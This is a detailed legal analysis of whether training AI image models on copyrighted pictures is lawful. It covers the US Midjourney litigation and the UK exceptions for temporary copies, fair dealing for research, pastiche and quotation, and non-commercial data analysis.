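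The film studios' cases focus more on what the generator produces. Disney and Universal sued Midjourney on 11 June 2025, calling its service "a virtual vending machine" for unauthorised copies of their works (quoted in Rosati, *The future of the movie industry in the wake of generative AI*). Warner Bros. Discovery sued Midjourney on 4 September, citing examples that included Superman and Bugs Bunny, and the court has since combined the two cases. Disney and other studios also sued MiniMax, a Chinese AI company, on 16 September. Alsup had stressed that the plaintiffs in *Bartz* alleged no infringing output, so his reasoning helps Midjourney much less if the studios prove that its service readily produces their characters.

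Stored training data can also become evidence, as in the Midjourney case. On 29 September 2026 a magistrate judge approved the parties' agreement requiring Midjourney to give the studios' lawyers and experts a complete copy of the pictures and videos used to train its video model and versions 4 to 8 of its image model. PayAuthors' *Magistrate judge approves a protocol under which Midjourney must copy all image* (2026) reports that the copy must include captions and any embeddings that Midjourney has kept. A named person must also swear that nothing is missing. A developer that routinely deletes training pictures would have less to hand over, but it must stop deleting relevant files once it can reasonably expect a lawsuit.

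Other disputes in the case relate only indirectly to training. In July 2026 Midjourney asked for judgment on the claim that it is liable for its users' infringements, citing a March Supreme Court ruling that limited such liability for internet providers. The studios reply that the ruling still allows claims against companies that intentionally promote infringement, according to Law360's *Disney, Warner Fight AI Co.'s Bid To Trim Copyright Case*. Midjourney also wants the studios to disclose their own use of AI (Grant, 2026, *Midjourney strikes back*). If the studios use generators trained in the same way, Midjourney could argue that the industry treats such training as normal, but this would not show that its own product leaves the studios' market unharmed.

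A court may rule on text models before one rules on image generators. In late October 2026, Midjourney and Runway asked to file briefs supporting OpenAI and Microsoft's fair use defense in a New York case, while some law professors and AI start-ups sided with the authors and publishers, according to PayAuthors' *Amicus briefs pile up on summary judgment in the OpenAI cases* (2026). A decision there would not bind the California judges, but it could influence them.

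### A generator compared with a classifier

A classifier is a model that assigns pictures labels such as "cat" or "cracked windscreen". Training one can require the same downloads, resized files and GPU batches as training a generator, but the user receives a word or a score instead of a picture. No American court appears to have ruled on exactly this kind of case, so the table shows how the four factors would probably apply.

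| Factor | Image generator | Classifier that outputs only labels |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Often similar to the originals', since people look at the output or publish it | Usually different, since the output only describes a picture |
| Nature of the works | Favours the owner if the pictures are creative | The same |
| Amount used | Whole pictures, some of which may reappear in outputs | Whole pictures, none of which reach the user |
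| Market harm | Outputs can compete with the originals; lost licence fees may also count | A label cannot replace a picture; lost licence fees may still count |

The closest appellate precedent for a classifier is probably *A.V. v. iParadigms* (2009). The company's plagiarism checker stored complete student essays and compared new ones with them, and the Fourth Circuit held that this was fair use. The company used the essays to detect copying, a different purpose from the coursework they were written for. The U.S. Copyright Office similarly places a generative model at the most transformative end of its scale when the developer restricts it to a task such as content moderation.

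A classifier's developer could still lose if the classifier competes directly with the source of its training material, as the tool in *Ross* did even though it generated nothing. The developer would also have a weak case if it copied a dataset made specifically for training, such as medical scans that specialists had labelled for sale to AI companies. Training would then be the dataset's original purpose, and the Office considers the risk of lost sales particularly clear in such cases.

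The distinction can also break down after training. The part of Stable Diffusion that interprets captions came from CLIP, a model trained for a different purpose. Similarly, if a company collects photographs to train a classifier and later uses the same files to train a generator, a court following *Warhol* would judge the second use separately. Deleting the files once the classifier is finished prevents that reuse.

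## UK law: the exception for temporary copies

In US law, deleting a training copy matters mainly as evidence of why the developer made it. In the UK, section 28A of the CDPA permits certain temporary copies, depending directly on how long they last and what they are for. Commercial companies can use this exception, as can individuals and researchers. Section 17(6) treats even pictures held briefly in memory as copies, so a developer that loads pictures into memory, computes from them and never saves them would probably rely on section 28A first.

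No UK court appears to have applied section 28A to AI training. Rulings about newspapers, football and web browsing suggest that it could cover images that software overwrites within seconds, though the "lawful use" condition makes even that uncertain. The rulings give little support to a developer that keeps its dataset.

### The conditions and the works covered

Section 28A took effect on 31 October 2003, when ministers amended the CDPA to match Article 5(1) of the EU's 2001 Information Society Directive. EU legislators had mainly wanted to protect web browsing, caching and the companies that carry internet traffic. Under *Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988, Section 28A* (1988), making a temporary copy does not infringe copyright if the copy meets four conditions:

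1. it is transient or incidental;
2. it is an integral and essential part of a technological process;
3. its sole purpose is to enable either a transmission in a network between third parties by an intermediary, or a lawful use of the work;
4. it has no independent economic significance.

A developer must satisfy all four conditions. The EU's Court of Justice reads them strictly because the exception limits the copyright owner's rights, but it said in 2011 that a strict reading must still leave the exception effective and allow new technologies to develop.

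The exception in section 28A covers artistic works, including photographs and drawings, but not computer programs or databases. A picture agency's catalogue can be a copyright database if its selection or arrangement is creative enough, so a developer that copied the whole catalogue might have a defence against the photographers but not against the agency. The UK also has a *database right*, which protects investment in gathering a database's contents. Section 28A refers only to copyright, so it gives no defence to a claim under that right.

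### EU rulings in UK courts

Most of the case law on these conditions comes from the EU's Court of Justice. Its rulings from before the end of 2020 remain part of UK law as "assimilated" case law, and they bind the High Court, where a copyright claim against a developer would normally start. The Court of Appeal and the Supreme Court can depart from them, but only under the cautious test the Supreme Court applies to its own past decisions. Parliament passed a looser test in 2023, but the government cancelled its planned start date the following year. In *TuneIn v Warner Music* (2021), a case about internet radio, the Court of Appeal declined to depart from the EU court's copyright rulings.

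The main EU rulings on temporary copies date from 2009 to 2017, so a High Court judge would have to follow them. EU rulings from 2021 onwards do not bind UK courts, but judges may take them into account. The UK Supreme Court's 2013 judgment on web browsing binds lower courts in its own right.

### Transient or incidental

The leading case on the meaning of "transient" concerned a process much like LAION's caption filtering. Infopaq, a Danish press-monitoring company, scanned newspapers. Its software converted each scanned page into text and deleted the scan, then searched the text for words its customers cared about and recorded each match with the five words on either side. The software then deleted the text file, and Infopaq printed the eleven-word extracts. A Danish publishers' association argued that Infopaq needed permission.

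In *Infopaq International v Danske Dagblades Forening* (2009), known as *Infopaq I*, the Court of Justice held that a copy is transient only if it lasts no longer than the process needs and the process deletes it without human intervention. The scans and text files might meet that test, but the printed extracts could not, because they would last until someone decided to throw them away.

A temporary copy can also qualify for the exception by being "incidental", as the courts explained in a dispute over Meltwater, another monitoring company. Meltwater searched news websites and gave its customers reports containing headlines and short extracts. The publishers' licensing agency said that customers needed a licence even to read the reports online, because a browser copies every page to the screen and to a cache on the hard disk. The High Court and the Court of Appeal agreed.

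The Supreme Court took the opposite view in *Public Relations Consultants Association v Newspaper Licensing Agency* (2013), but asked the Court of Justice to confirm it. Lord Sumption, who gave the judgment, said that storage and deletion must follow automatically from the user's decision to start or stop the process, with no further decision about the copy itself. The Court of Justice agreed in 2014 that the exception could apply to browsing. It held that copies on the screen are transient, even though the reader decides how long to keep the page open. It also held that cached copies, which stay on the disk after the reader has left the site, are incidental because they neither exist nor serve a purpose independently of browsing.

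*Meltwater* protects readers but is less useful to a company in Meltwater's own position. Meltwater ran the software that scraped the news sites, and it had accepted that it needed a licence to provide its service. The exception did not cover reports sent by email, because an email stays on the recipient's disk until they delete it.

A batch of images on a GPU should count as transient, because the next batch automatically overwrites it. It is harder to argue that saved files are transient. One stage of Stable Diffusion's training used images repeatedly and took over three days, at the speed implied by the model card. Files needed for a second pass would have had to stay on disk for much of that time, unless the developer downloaded them again.

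No ruling sets a maximum duration for a temporary copy, and a browser may keep a cached picture for weeks. A developer could therefore argue that the relevant process is the whole training run, and that a script deletes each file after its last use. A photographer would reply that the process is a single training step, and that the saved file is kept for later steps. *Infopaq I* does not settle how broadly to define the process. But files that stay until an engineer decides to erase them are not transient on either definition. If the developer also keeps them for another model, they are not incidental either, because they then have a purpose outside the run.

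### Integral and essential

In its second ruling in the *Infopaq* case, *Infopaq II* (2012), the Court of Justice held that a copy is integral and essential if it is made entirely within the technological process and the process could not work "correctly and efficiently" without it. A person may start or finish the process by hand, so the copies could qualify even though Infopaq's staff had to feed newspaper pages into a scanner.

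Training copies meet this condition fairly easily, because a computer cannot process a photograph without loading it. The reference to efficiency also helps a developer justify resized pictures or files kept on disk during a run to avoid repeated downloads. It does not help with copies made outside the process, such as a backup archive or a folder that engineers browse for examples.

### Lawful use, and the circularity in it

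The first permitted purpose, network transmission by an intermediary, protects the internet provider that carries a photograph from a website to a developer. The developer is the recipient, so it can't rely on this purpose and has to show that the copy's sole purpose is to enable a lawful use.

Relying on section 28A to permit training looks circular. A developer needs the section because its training copies would otherwise infringe, but the section applies only if those copies enable a lawful use. If the use is training, and training consists of making copies, then training is lawful only if section 28A already applies.

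The courts have avoided circular reasoning by assessing the use separately from the temporary copies that enable it. *Football Association Premier League v QC Leisure* (2011) concerned people in Britain who watched football with foreign satellite decoder cards. The decoder and the television made brief copies of the broadcast. The Court of Justice held that a use is lawful if the copyright owner has authorised it or if legislation does not restrict it, and no legislation restricted receiving and watching a broadcast in private. Showing the match to customers in a pub was a different act, which the owner could control. In *Infopaq II*, the court applied the same test to writing summaries of newspaper articles. The publishers had not authorised the summaries, but neither EU nor Danish law restricted writing them.

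Lord Sumption went further in *Meltwater*, saying that a use is lawful if it complies with the legislation on copying, including the temporary copies exception itself. On this approach, a court ignores the temporary copies and asks whether anything else would infringe.

LAION's software leaves only a score after comparing a picture with its caption, and a training step leaves only a small change to the model's weights. The CDPA gives owners control over acts such as copying a work, distributing copies and communicating it to the public, but not over calculating numbers from it. The court in *Getty* held that the weights were not an infringing copy. If a court treated the calculation as the "use" under the temporary-copies exception, training could therefore be lawful even without the photographer's consent.

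Photographers can answer that Lord Sumption was partly influenced by the position of ordinary readers, who have never infringed copyright by looking at a printed page, even a pirated one. A company that processes a billion photographs to build a product is not obviously in a similar position. Infopaq is a better comparison for the developer because it was a business using software to analyse other people's work, but its customers received information about newspaper articles rather than new articles.

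A second answer is that the non-commercial limit in section 29A, the data-analysis exception, would seem pointless if section 28A already allowed companies to copy works for analysis. Developers can reply that section 29A also covers copies that a researcher keeps, so the limit would still have a purpose. They have some support in the EU's 2019 copyright directive. According to its preamble, the temporary copies exception should continue to apply to data mining that needs no copies beyond that exception's scope. But the UK did not implement the directive, so the preamble is only a guide to how EU legislators understood Article 5(1).

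Memorisation could also defeat the defence. If a model can reproduce a particular photograph, the photographer can argue that the temporary copy's sole purpose was not a lawful use, because it helped to make a lasting copy inside the model. In *GEMA v OpenAI* (2025), a Munich court held that song lyrics memorised by OpenAI's models were reproductions. Wyczik's *Lost in (incidental) memorization* criticises the court for mistaking training for copying. A British claimant would have to persuade a judge to distinguish *Getty* and provide evidence about the particular photograph.

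The source of the pictures matters too. In *Stichting Brein v Wullems* (2017), the Court of Justice held that the exception did not cover the temporary copies made when people streamed pirated films through links on a media player they had bought, since they deliberately used an unauthorised source. A developer that loaded photographs from a pirate archive would probably fail for the same reason, even if it erased them within a second. A website's ban on scraping is different, because the court's definition of lawful use depends on legislation and not on a site's terms. The site's owner might still sue for breach of contract.

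### No independent economic significance

A temporary copy can have economic value and still qualify for the exception. The copies in *QC Leisure* let people watch matches they would otherwise have paid more to see, but the court held that the copies had no *independent* economic significance because they brought no advantage beyond receiving the broadcast.

*Infopaq II* identified two ways a copy can fail. The first is that the copier can profit from the temporary copy itself, beyond any profit from the lawful use. A developer earns its money from the finished model and does not sell the contents of GPU memory, though it would clearly profit from the copies if it sold its stored dataset. Photographers' wish to be paid does not show that the developer profits from the copy separately from the use, just as the Danish publishers' wish to charge Infopaq did not. This weakens the argument photographers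 could make that the right to make these copies has a market value because picture agencies charge for training licences, sometimes a few cents per image.

A copy can also fail the test if the work has been changed, because the copy then enables the use of something different. Training software often crops and shrinks pictures, and Stable Diffusion's converts them into latents and adds noise. Shrinking a photograph seems a minor change, but a noisy latent is harder to describe as the same work. Developers can point out that Infopaq's software turned scanned pages into searchable text, and that the court did not rule this out but left the national judges to apply the test. If the noise has made the picture unrecoverable, a developer could also argue that the result is no longer a copy and needs no exception.

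### Kneschke v LAION

A German court has applied the same conditions to a training image. The photographer Robert Kneschke sued LAION for downloading one of his pictures while building its dataset. The picture came from a stock agency's website that prohibited automated downloading, according to Hogan Lovells' *Robert Kneschke v. LAION e.V*. Freshfields' *AI training copyright part 2* reports that LAION's defences were temporary copying, data mining and the photographer's implied consent.

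In September 2024 the Regional Court of Hamburg held that LAION's copying of a picture fell outside section 44a of the German Copyright Act, which implements Article 5(1) of the 2001 directive (Pukas and Nordemann 2024, *German Regional Court (Landgericht) of Hamburg paves the way*). The court found that the copy was neither transient nor incidental. LAION said its software had deleted the file automatically, but it did not show how long the file had lasted, and the court attributed the deletion to LAION's own programming choices. The court also regarded the download as a deliberate step before the analysis, not a by-product of it.

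A British judge might find parts of this reasoning persuasive. A developer in the UK would also have to prove how long its files lasted. The point about programming is less convincing, because someone has to program any automatic deletion, and *Infopaq I* required only that the process delete the copy without human intervention.

The court's view of the download as a separate, earlier step is harder to assess. It is a sensible reading of "incidental", because a copy that someone sets out to obtain is not really a by-product. But Infopaq's staff also set out to copy newspapers, and the Court of Justice accepted that their scans could be a transient part of the process. If the two approaches conflict, a High Court judge would have to follow *Infopaq*.

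LAION won anyway, because the Hamburg appeal court applied Germany's exception for data mining in scientific research. LAION's victory therefore does not support a defence based on temporary copying. *Robert Kneschke v LAION* (2025), from Technology's Legal Edge, reports that the court dismissed Kneschke's appeal on 10 December 2025. Hogan Lovells list the case as pending before Germany's Federal Court of Justice, but no German ruling binds a British court.

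### The EU opinion on Google's Gemini

The Court of Justice is now considering its first case on generative AI. Like Company, a Hungarian publisher of news websites, sued Google over its Gemini chatbot. According to the law firm William Fry, Google relied on the exceptions for temporary acts of reproduction and for data mining. The court can therefore consider how the exception for temporary acts applies to training.

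Advocate General Szpunar's opinion of 3 November 2026 offers little on that question. In the part about training, he tests the copies against the data-mining exception in Article 4 of the 2019 directive, and none of the headings there mentions temporary copies. His outline of the legislation quotes the reproduction right in the 2001 directive but not Article 5(1). In a later heading he writes that "technical reproductions" may be "freely permitted" in some circumstances, but that heading concerns articles that a chatbot fetches to answer a user's question. The court's press release, *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (CJEU, 2026), also gives the data-mining exception as the basis for his conclusion that training is generally lawful.

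That exception has its own limits. On Szpunar's reading, developers may not use obviously illegal sources such as pirate sites (Cornelißen, 2026, *EuGH-Gutachten*). Publishers can also opt out (Rijo, 2026, *Google's Gemini can infringe press rights in 2 ways*). Szpunar cautioned that some of his views on these hypothetical questions were provisional.

EU developers need the temporary copies exception less than UK developers do, because Article 4 allows commercial data mining. Bonadio (2026), in *Preserving balance in the EU digital single market*, argues that training a language model is not reproduction as such, and that the data-mining exception permits any temporary copies it does involve. Commercial developers in the UK cannot make the data-mining argument.

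In a consultation that opened in December 2024, the British government asked whether the exception in section 28A needed clarifying for AI training. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) said that ministers would not reform copyright until they were confident that changes would meet their aims. For now, courts would have to apply the 2003 wording.

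### Seconds, one training run, or months

The table applies the four conditions to an unlicensed photograph from an ordinary website. In the first column, software streams the photograph into memory, uses it and overwrites it. In the second, a script saves the file and deletes it after one training run. In the third, the developer keeps the file for future projects. The entries are inferences from the cases above.

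| Condition | Seconds, in memory | One training run, on disk | Months, on disk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transient or incidental | Yes | Arguable, if deletion is automatic | No |
| Integral and essential | Yes | Probably | No, once the run has ended |
| Sole purpose is a lawful use | Uncertain | Uncertain | Unlikely, if the file awaits other uses |
| No independent economic significance | Probably met | Probably met, if the developer uses the file only for that run | Doubtful |

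Only the first case fits easily within the exception, and even there the developer must show that the use is lawful. The developer is more likely to succeed with a classifier or a caption score than with an image generator, because a court could more easily see the output as information about the picture. The second case depends on whether a judge accepts a whole training run, lasting days or weeks, as one technological process. A developer would be unwise to count on that, because *Infopaq I* took a strict approach.

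Every copy needs a defence, so a developer who relies on section 28A for the pixels in memory also needs a defence for the file they came from. To rely on section 28A for every copy, the developer would have to stream each picture from the web, process it immediately and keep no latents from which software could rebuild it. For a second pass, it would have to download the picture again. LAION's filtering came close to this where the same machine downloaded, scored and erased the pictures. The shrunken pictures that LAION kept for internal use would have needed a different exception.

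## UK law: fair dealing

A developer that keeps its training pictures on disk will usually fall outside the temporary copies exception. Fair dealing has no time limit, so it can cover files kept for years, but only if the copying serves a purpose listed in the CDPA. Commercial training probably serves none of these purposes, in which case the defence fails before a court considers whether the copying was fair. A university lab is more likely to have a listed purpose, but it would still have to show that copying millions of whole pictures was fair.

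No British court appears to have applied fair dealing to AI training. Slaughter and May report that Getty dropped its training claim against Stability AI in closing statements at trial. The law therefore has to be inferred from cases about maps, newspapers, a book on Scientology and a comedy show.

### The listed purposes

In a 1973 case about the magazine *Private Eye*, the judge said that the dealing must be fair for the approved purpose, not for some other purpose or in general. Courts also judge the purpose objectively. In 1999 the Court of Appeal held that "for the purpose of" means much the same as "in the context of", and that a sincere belief in one's purpose is not enough.

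The Court of Appeal applied that approach in *Hyde Park Residence Ltd v Yelland & Ors* (2000). *The Sun* had printed stills from a security video of Princess Diana and Dodi Fayed at a house in Paris on the day before they died, and argued that it was reporting current events. Lord Justice Aldous read the article and concluded that the newspaper had used the stills to expose false statements by Dodi's father, not to report the visit. By the same reasoning, an AI company's product development does not become research just because the company describes it that way.

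The table sets out the purposes most relevant to images. The last column is inference.

| Purpose | Main limits | Would training fit? |
|---|---|---|
| Research (section 29) | Non-commercial only | Yes, if no commercial use is in view |
| Private study (section 29) | Not for any direct or indirect commercial purpose | Possibly, for a student training a small model in order to learn |
| Criticism or review (section 30) | The work must already be available to the public | No |
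| Quotation (section 30) | The same, and no longer than the purpose requires | Probably not |
| Reporting current events (section 30) | Does not cover photographs | No |
| Caricature, parody or pastiche (section 30A) | No limit on commercial use | Probably not |
| Illustration for instruction (section 32) | Non-commercial, and for that purpose only | Only a classroom demonstration |

The exception for reporting current events in section 30 of the *Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988* applies to any work "other than a photograph". *The Sun* could invoke it only because its stills came from a film, which the Act treats separately from photographs. A developer training on drawings or video frames would also avoid the exclusion for photographs, but the exception would not apply because training a model is not reporting current events.

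The exception for criticism does not cover training, for a similar reason. If a researcher found offensive pictures in a dataset and printed a few of them in an article criticising them, the exception would cover the printed pictures but not the millions of files used to train a model.

The teaching exception covers copying that illustrates a point for human students. Rosati therefore rejects applying it to model training by analogy with a person's learning, a comparison developers sometimes make. A lecturer who trained a small model in class to show how training works might still qualify.

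### What makes research commercial

British law once allowed fair dealing for commercial research. Derclaye (2008), in *Of maps, Crown copyright, research and the environment*, explains that Parliament had declined to exclude it because the line between commercial and non-commercial research is often hard to draw, but an EU directive forced the change in 2003. Section 29 of the CDPA (*Part I Copyright*) now covers only "research for a non-commercial purpose".

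The leading case is about digital maps, which, like photographs, are artistic works in UK law. Green Amps, a wind turbine company, employed a student who had been using a university map service with another student's password. After he left, the company found the login details on its computers and used them to download maps of all of Great Britain in three formats. An annual licence for one computer would have cost more than £16,000. Green Amps was building a mapping tool for its planning applications, and argued that the tool was still in research and development and not yet in commercial use.

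In *Controller of HM Stationery Office & Anor v Green Amps Ltd* (2007), the High Court held that Green Amps' research was for a commercial purpose because the company intended to use the tool in its business. The judge quoted a leading textbook, *Copinger*, which suggests that research falls outside the exception if, "at the time it is conducted", somebody contemplates or intends an eventual use with some commercial value. Green Amps sought permission to appeal in 2008, but the Court of Appeal held that the judgment against it was correct, according to the case summary *Controller of HM Stationery Office and Another v Green Amps Ltd*.

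Most commercial AI developers would lose, as Green Amps did, because their research has a commercial purpose. A company that trains an experimental image generator in the hope of selling it is in much the same position, even if it never releases the first version. A court applying section 29 would not need to consider how transformative the use was, how quickly the company deleted the pictures or whether any photographer lost a sale.

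A commercial body can still, in theory, carry out non-commercial research, according to *The text and data mining copyright exception in the UK*, an article by the law firm Bristows on the same words in section 29A. An example might be a company's safety team that trains a model only to measure how often it memorises pictures, and publishes the results. The company would have to show that it did not also plan to use the findings to improve a product.

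### A lab with company funding

If a company pays a university lab to train an image model, the funding alone may not make the research commercial. Under the preamble to the EU directive, the activity itself determines whether research is non-commercial, and an institution's structure and funding are "not the decisive factors". A British judge would probably still consult the preamble, because section 29 took its present wording from that directive.

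The terms of the funding therefore probably matter more than its source. The purpose looks non-commercial if the company gives an unrestricted grant and the lab publishes whatever it finds. But if the company chooses the task and has an option to license the finished model, both parties have a commercial use in mind when the lab copies the pictures, and *Green Amps* suggests that the defence fails.

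The position is less clear if the company receives no special rights but hopes to use the published results. Rosati would exclude research that is even indirectly or potentially commercial. Taken literally, that would rule out most engineering research, since a business might one day use almost any of it. *Copinger*'s wording excludes less research because it requires somebody to contemplate or intend the commercial use. A court could reasonably decide that a general hope of industrial benefit is too remote, but no ruling settles the point.

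### A research model that is later sold

A lab might instead train a model for a scientific paper, with no plan to sell it, and receive an offer for it from a company two years later. On *Copinger*'s test, the later sale should not make the original copying unlawful, because the court looks at what the researchers contemplated when they did the research. Derclaye, however, argues that research must be non-commercial from beginning to end, and that an academic who reuses substantial parts of someone's work in a book sold for profit was doing commercial research from the start.

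*Copinger*'s approach is easier to apply, since a researcher cannot know what somebody will offer for the results years later. But a sale would make a judge look closely at the lab's earlier intentions. Grant applications, patent filings and emails about founding a company could show that the lab was considering a sale from the start. Green Amps lost partly because its own report described the mapping tool as part of a "Commercial Tool Kit".

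Even if the original training was lawful, the buyer could not rely on the lab's research purpose for new copies. If the buyer loaded the stored pictures again to train an improved version for sale, it would need a licence or another defence. On the High Court's reasoning in *Getty*, the model's weights are not an infringing copy, so the buyer may be able to use the model without copying any pictures.

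### How courts judge fairness

The CDPA does not define fairness, so judges have developed the test case by case.

In *Hubbard and Another v. Vosper and Another* (1971), Vosper, a former Scientologist, had quoted at length from the founder's writings in a critical book. The Court of Appeal lifted an order blocking publication because Vosper might have a good defence. Lord Denning called fair dealing a question of degree and, in the end, "a matter of impression". He considered how much Vosper had quoted, how the length of the extracts compared with that of the comments on them, and whether Vosper had used the material for a rival purpose. Lord Justice Megaw added that copying an entire work can be fair, giving the example of a parishioner who objects to a tombstone epitaph and quotes all of it in a letter to the parish magazine.

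The most widely used list of factors comes from *Ashdown v Telegraph* (2001). The *Sunday Telegraph* had printed long extracts from a confidential minute that Paddy Ashdown, a former leader of the Liberal Democrats, had written about a meeting at 10 Downing Street. He was planning to publish his diaries, as the Law Gazette's *Copyright* reports. The Court of Appeal approved a textbook passage that ranks three factors:

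1. whether the use competes commercially with the owner's exploitation of the work, which is "by far the most important" factor;
2. whether the work had already been published, and especially whether the user obtained unpublished material by underhand means;
3. how much of the work the user took, and how important that part was.

According to Casemine's *Ashdown v. Telegraph Group Ltd*, the newspaper lost because its extracts were commercially damaging and longer than necessary to show that its story was authentic.

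*Hyde Park* shows how much the source of the material can matter. The Court of Appeal asked whether "a fair minded and honest person" would have used the stills as *The Sun* had. Aldous thought not, even if the newspaper had been reporting current events. *The Sun* had paid for unpublished pictures that a security guard had taken dishonestly, and had covered more than a third of a page with them when the article could have just stated how long the visit lasted.

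### Millions of whole pictures

These factors matter most to a non-commercial lab, since a commercial developer would normally have failed already.

A study or a classifier does not compete with photographs by replacing them, but a free image generator might, because people could use its pictures instead of buying from a photographer. Picture agencies can also argue that any unlicensed training competes with their sales of training licences. *Green Amps* supports that argument, because the judge rated the company's copying very high on competition with the owner, whose main income came from licensing maps, even though the company did not sell maps.

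Two of the American judges rejected a similar argument about lost training fees as circular, but English courts may be more receptive to it. In a 2016 case about cricket clips, Mr Justice Arnold said that a court should consider both present and future ways an owner might earn money from a work, and how far the owner ought to control the kind of use in question. The second point could help a lab, because a judge could decide that photographers should not control non-commercial research even if some of them would like to charge for it.

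The amount copied is a more serious difficulty. The government guidance *Exceptions to copyright* describes the research exception as allowing "limited extracts", and gives copying a whole film instead of buying the DVD as an example of unfair use. The Copyright Tribunal has also said that photocopying a whole textbook would be unfair, even for private study. A lab can cite Megaw's example of an epitaph, which may be fair to quote in full. Part of a photograph is often useless for training, and Derclaye accepts that graphs and drawings generally have to be reproduced in full to make sense. The lab should also be able to show that a smaller dataset would not have been enough to answer its research question, because needing each picture in full does not explain why it needs millions of them.

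It is uncertain whether a court would count the millions of images together. A photographer can complain only about the pictures they own, perhaps a single file in the dataset. An agency whose entire catalogue is in the dataset has a much stronger complaint. According to the passage approved in *Ashdown*, regularly taking small amounts can also be unfair. Wolters Kluwer's *England And Wales Cricket Board Ltd & Anor v. Tixdaq Ltd* reports that the defendants lost over short clips because the clips harmed the owners commercially and went beyond what was needed to inform the public.

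The remaining factors often favour a lab that copies images from the open web, because those images are already published. The lab would lose that advantage if it used a pirate archive or, like Green Amps, someone else's password. A website's ban on copying would not necessarily defeat the lab's defence, since section 29 makes contract terms unenforceable if they prevent copying that the section permits.

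The courts in these cases did not treat deletion as a factor. Deleting the pictures could still help a lab indirectly, because a deleted file cannot leak, replace a purchase or end up in a commercial product. It would not reduce the amount the lab had copied. A lab studying a few thousand published pictures would have a reasonable claim to fairness. The claim looks doubtful for a lab using hundreds of millions, especially where agencies offer affordable research licences. Such a lab would do better to rely first on section 29A, which does not mention fair dealing.

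Section 29 also excludes from fair dealing any copying by someone other than the researcher if that person has reason to believe it will give several people substantially the same material, at about the same time and for the same purpose. An organisation that copied a billion pictures and sent them to fifty universities would probably break this rule. LAION avoids much of the problem by publishing links, from which each researcher downloads the pictures separately.

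### Acknowledging the pictures

Non-commercial research must also carry a "sufficient acknowledgement". According to the University of Reading's *Copyright Exceptions*, this means identifying the work and its author. Under the CDPA, a title or other description is enough to identify the work, and the author of a published work can go unnamed only if it was published anonymously. Private study and pastiche need no acknowledgement.

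A lab using a few hundred photographs could publish a list of their titles and photographers. A list of web addresses, like LAION's, would help to identify the pictures but often not name the photographers. Section 29 does not require acknowledgement where it "would be impossible for reasons of practicality or otherwise". This exception probably covers pictures with no credit anywhere on the page, and may cover a dataset so large that nobody could research every author.

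The claim that acknowledgement was impossible is weaker if the photographers' names were available. Many image files contain the photographer's name in their metadata, stock agencies usually print a credit beside the picture, and software could collect these credits automatically during the download. A lab that discarded them while resizing the files would have difficulty making that claim, since it had caused the problem itself. The safest course is to keep the credits, publish them with the web addresses and record why any are missing.

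### Could pastiche or quotation cover training?

Pastiche is probably a commercial developer's best hope among the listed purposes. Section 30A of the *Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988* does not exclude commercial uses, and a contract cannot override it. The main British ruling, *Shazam v Only Fools* (2022), concerned a dining show in which actors played characters from the sitcom *Only Fools and Horses*. The judge defined pastiche as a use that imitates the style of another work or combines several existing works in a medley, with a result noticeably different from the original in either case.

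Many people use image generators to imitate a style, and some of their pictures would meet that definition. A developer could argue that the exception must also cover the copies needed to make a pastiche. A cartoonist who photographs a painting to work out how to imitate it has made a copy for the purpose of pastiche, even if nobody else sees the photograph. Permitting the finished cartoon but not the preparation for it would be odd. On this argument, training is the same kind of preparation, done once for many pictures.

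The comparison fails because the cartoonist copies with a particular pastiche in mind, whereas a developer copies pictures before any user has asked for anything. Users later request product photographs, diagrams and holiday scenes as well as imitations. Judged objectively, the purpose of the copying is to build a general tool. If the chance that someone might later use the tool for pastiche were enough, the chance that someone might use it for criticism would be enough too, and the statutory list of purposes would exclude very little. The judge in *Shazam* refused to read pastiche so broadly that section 30A would become "a general fair use provision".

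Training is hard to describe as quotation, even though section 30 permits quotation "for criticism or review or otherwise". A developer could argue that "otherwise" includes training, and cite Megaw's example of an epitaph to show that a quotation can be a whole work. But people quote a work to show part of it to somebody. In *Pelham v Hütter* (2019), which binds the High Court, the EU's Court of Justice held that a quotation must enter into a dialogue with the work, and that this is impossible if nobody can identify the work. Viewers of a generated picture can rarely identify the photographs that influenced it.

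Research and private study can cover copies that nobody else sees, because these purposes describe what the copier is doing. Criticism, quotation, news reporting and pastiche instead concern something a person makes or shows to others. Training copies might later support such a work, but they are not yet part of one.

A narrower project could come closer to pastiche, such as an artist training a small model on one illustrator's drawings solely to make a series of pictures in that style. The purpose might qualify, but the use would be hard to defend as fair if the artist copied the illustrator's whole portfolio and the results competed for the same commissions. In *Shazam*, the judge held that the dining show would have been unfair even if it had been a pastiche, because it took the characters wholesale and might have drawn customers away from an authorised musical. The owner did not have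 to prove that it had lost any customers.

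## UK law: the exception for data analysis and the proposals to widen it

Section 29A of the CDPA, the exception for data analysis, allows researchers who meet its conditions to copy entire works in any number without showing that their dealing was fair. This helps a university lab that copies hundreds of millions of whole pictures, which may be unable to show fairness. The section sets no deadline for deleting the copies, but it covers only non-commercial research. Since 2022, a Conservative and a Labour government have each proposed a similar exception for companies and then backed away from it.

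No British court appears to have applied section 29A to AI training, so how it applies to images has to be inferred from its wording, official guidance and rulings on other parts of the Act.

### The conditions of section 29A

Ministers inserted section 29A after section 29, the fair dealing exception for research, through *The Copyright and Rights in Performances (Research, Education, Libraries and Archives) Regulations* (2014). Section 29A permits "the making of a copy" rather than "fair dealing" with a work, so a court applying it has no reason to ask how much the researcher took or whether the owner lost a sale. Those questions would suit data analysis badly, because software usually has to process many whole works to find a pattern.

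The limits come from the conditions in section 29A of the *Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988*:

1. the person who makes the copy, and the person who will analyse it, both have lawful access to the work;
2. the purpose of the copy is a "computational analysis of anything recorded in the work";
3. the sole purpose of that analysis is non-commercial research;
4. a sufficient acknowledgement accompanies the copy, unless this is impossible for practical or other reasons.

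Even if the copy meets all four conditions, the researcher infringes copyright by transferring it to someone else or using it for another purpose without the owner's permission.

"Non-commercial" probably has the same meaning in section 29A as in section 29, so a company developing a product would not qualify here either. Section 29A is stricter in one respect, because research must be the "sole" purpose. If a lab trains an image generator partly to study memorisation and partly to give the public a free drawing tool, it would probably fall outside the exception, because the second purpose isn't research, even if it is non-commercial. The research does not have to be scientific, as Bristows point out, so a historian could analyse thousands of press photographs to see how fashions changed.

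The acknowledgement condition resembles the one for fair dealing, but here the credit must accompany the copy. A lab can meet it by storing the photographer's name and the picture's title or web address with each file.

A contract cannot override the exception. If a picture agency's terms forbid subscribers to copy pictures for analysis, the agency cannot enforce that ban against a researcher who meets the exception's conditions, though it can still charge for the subscription.

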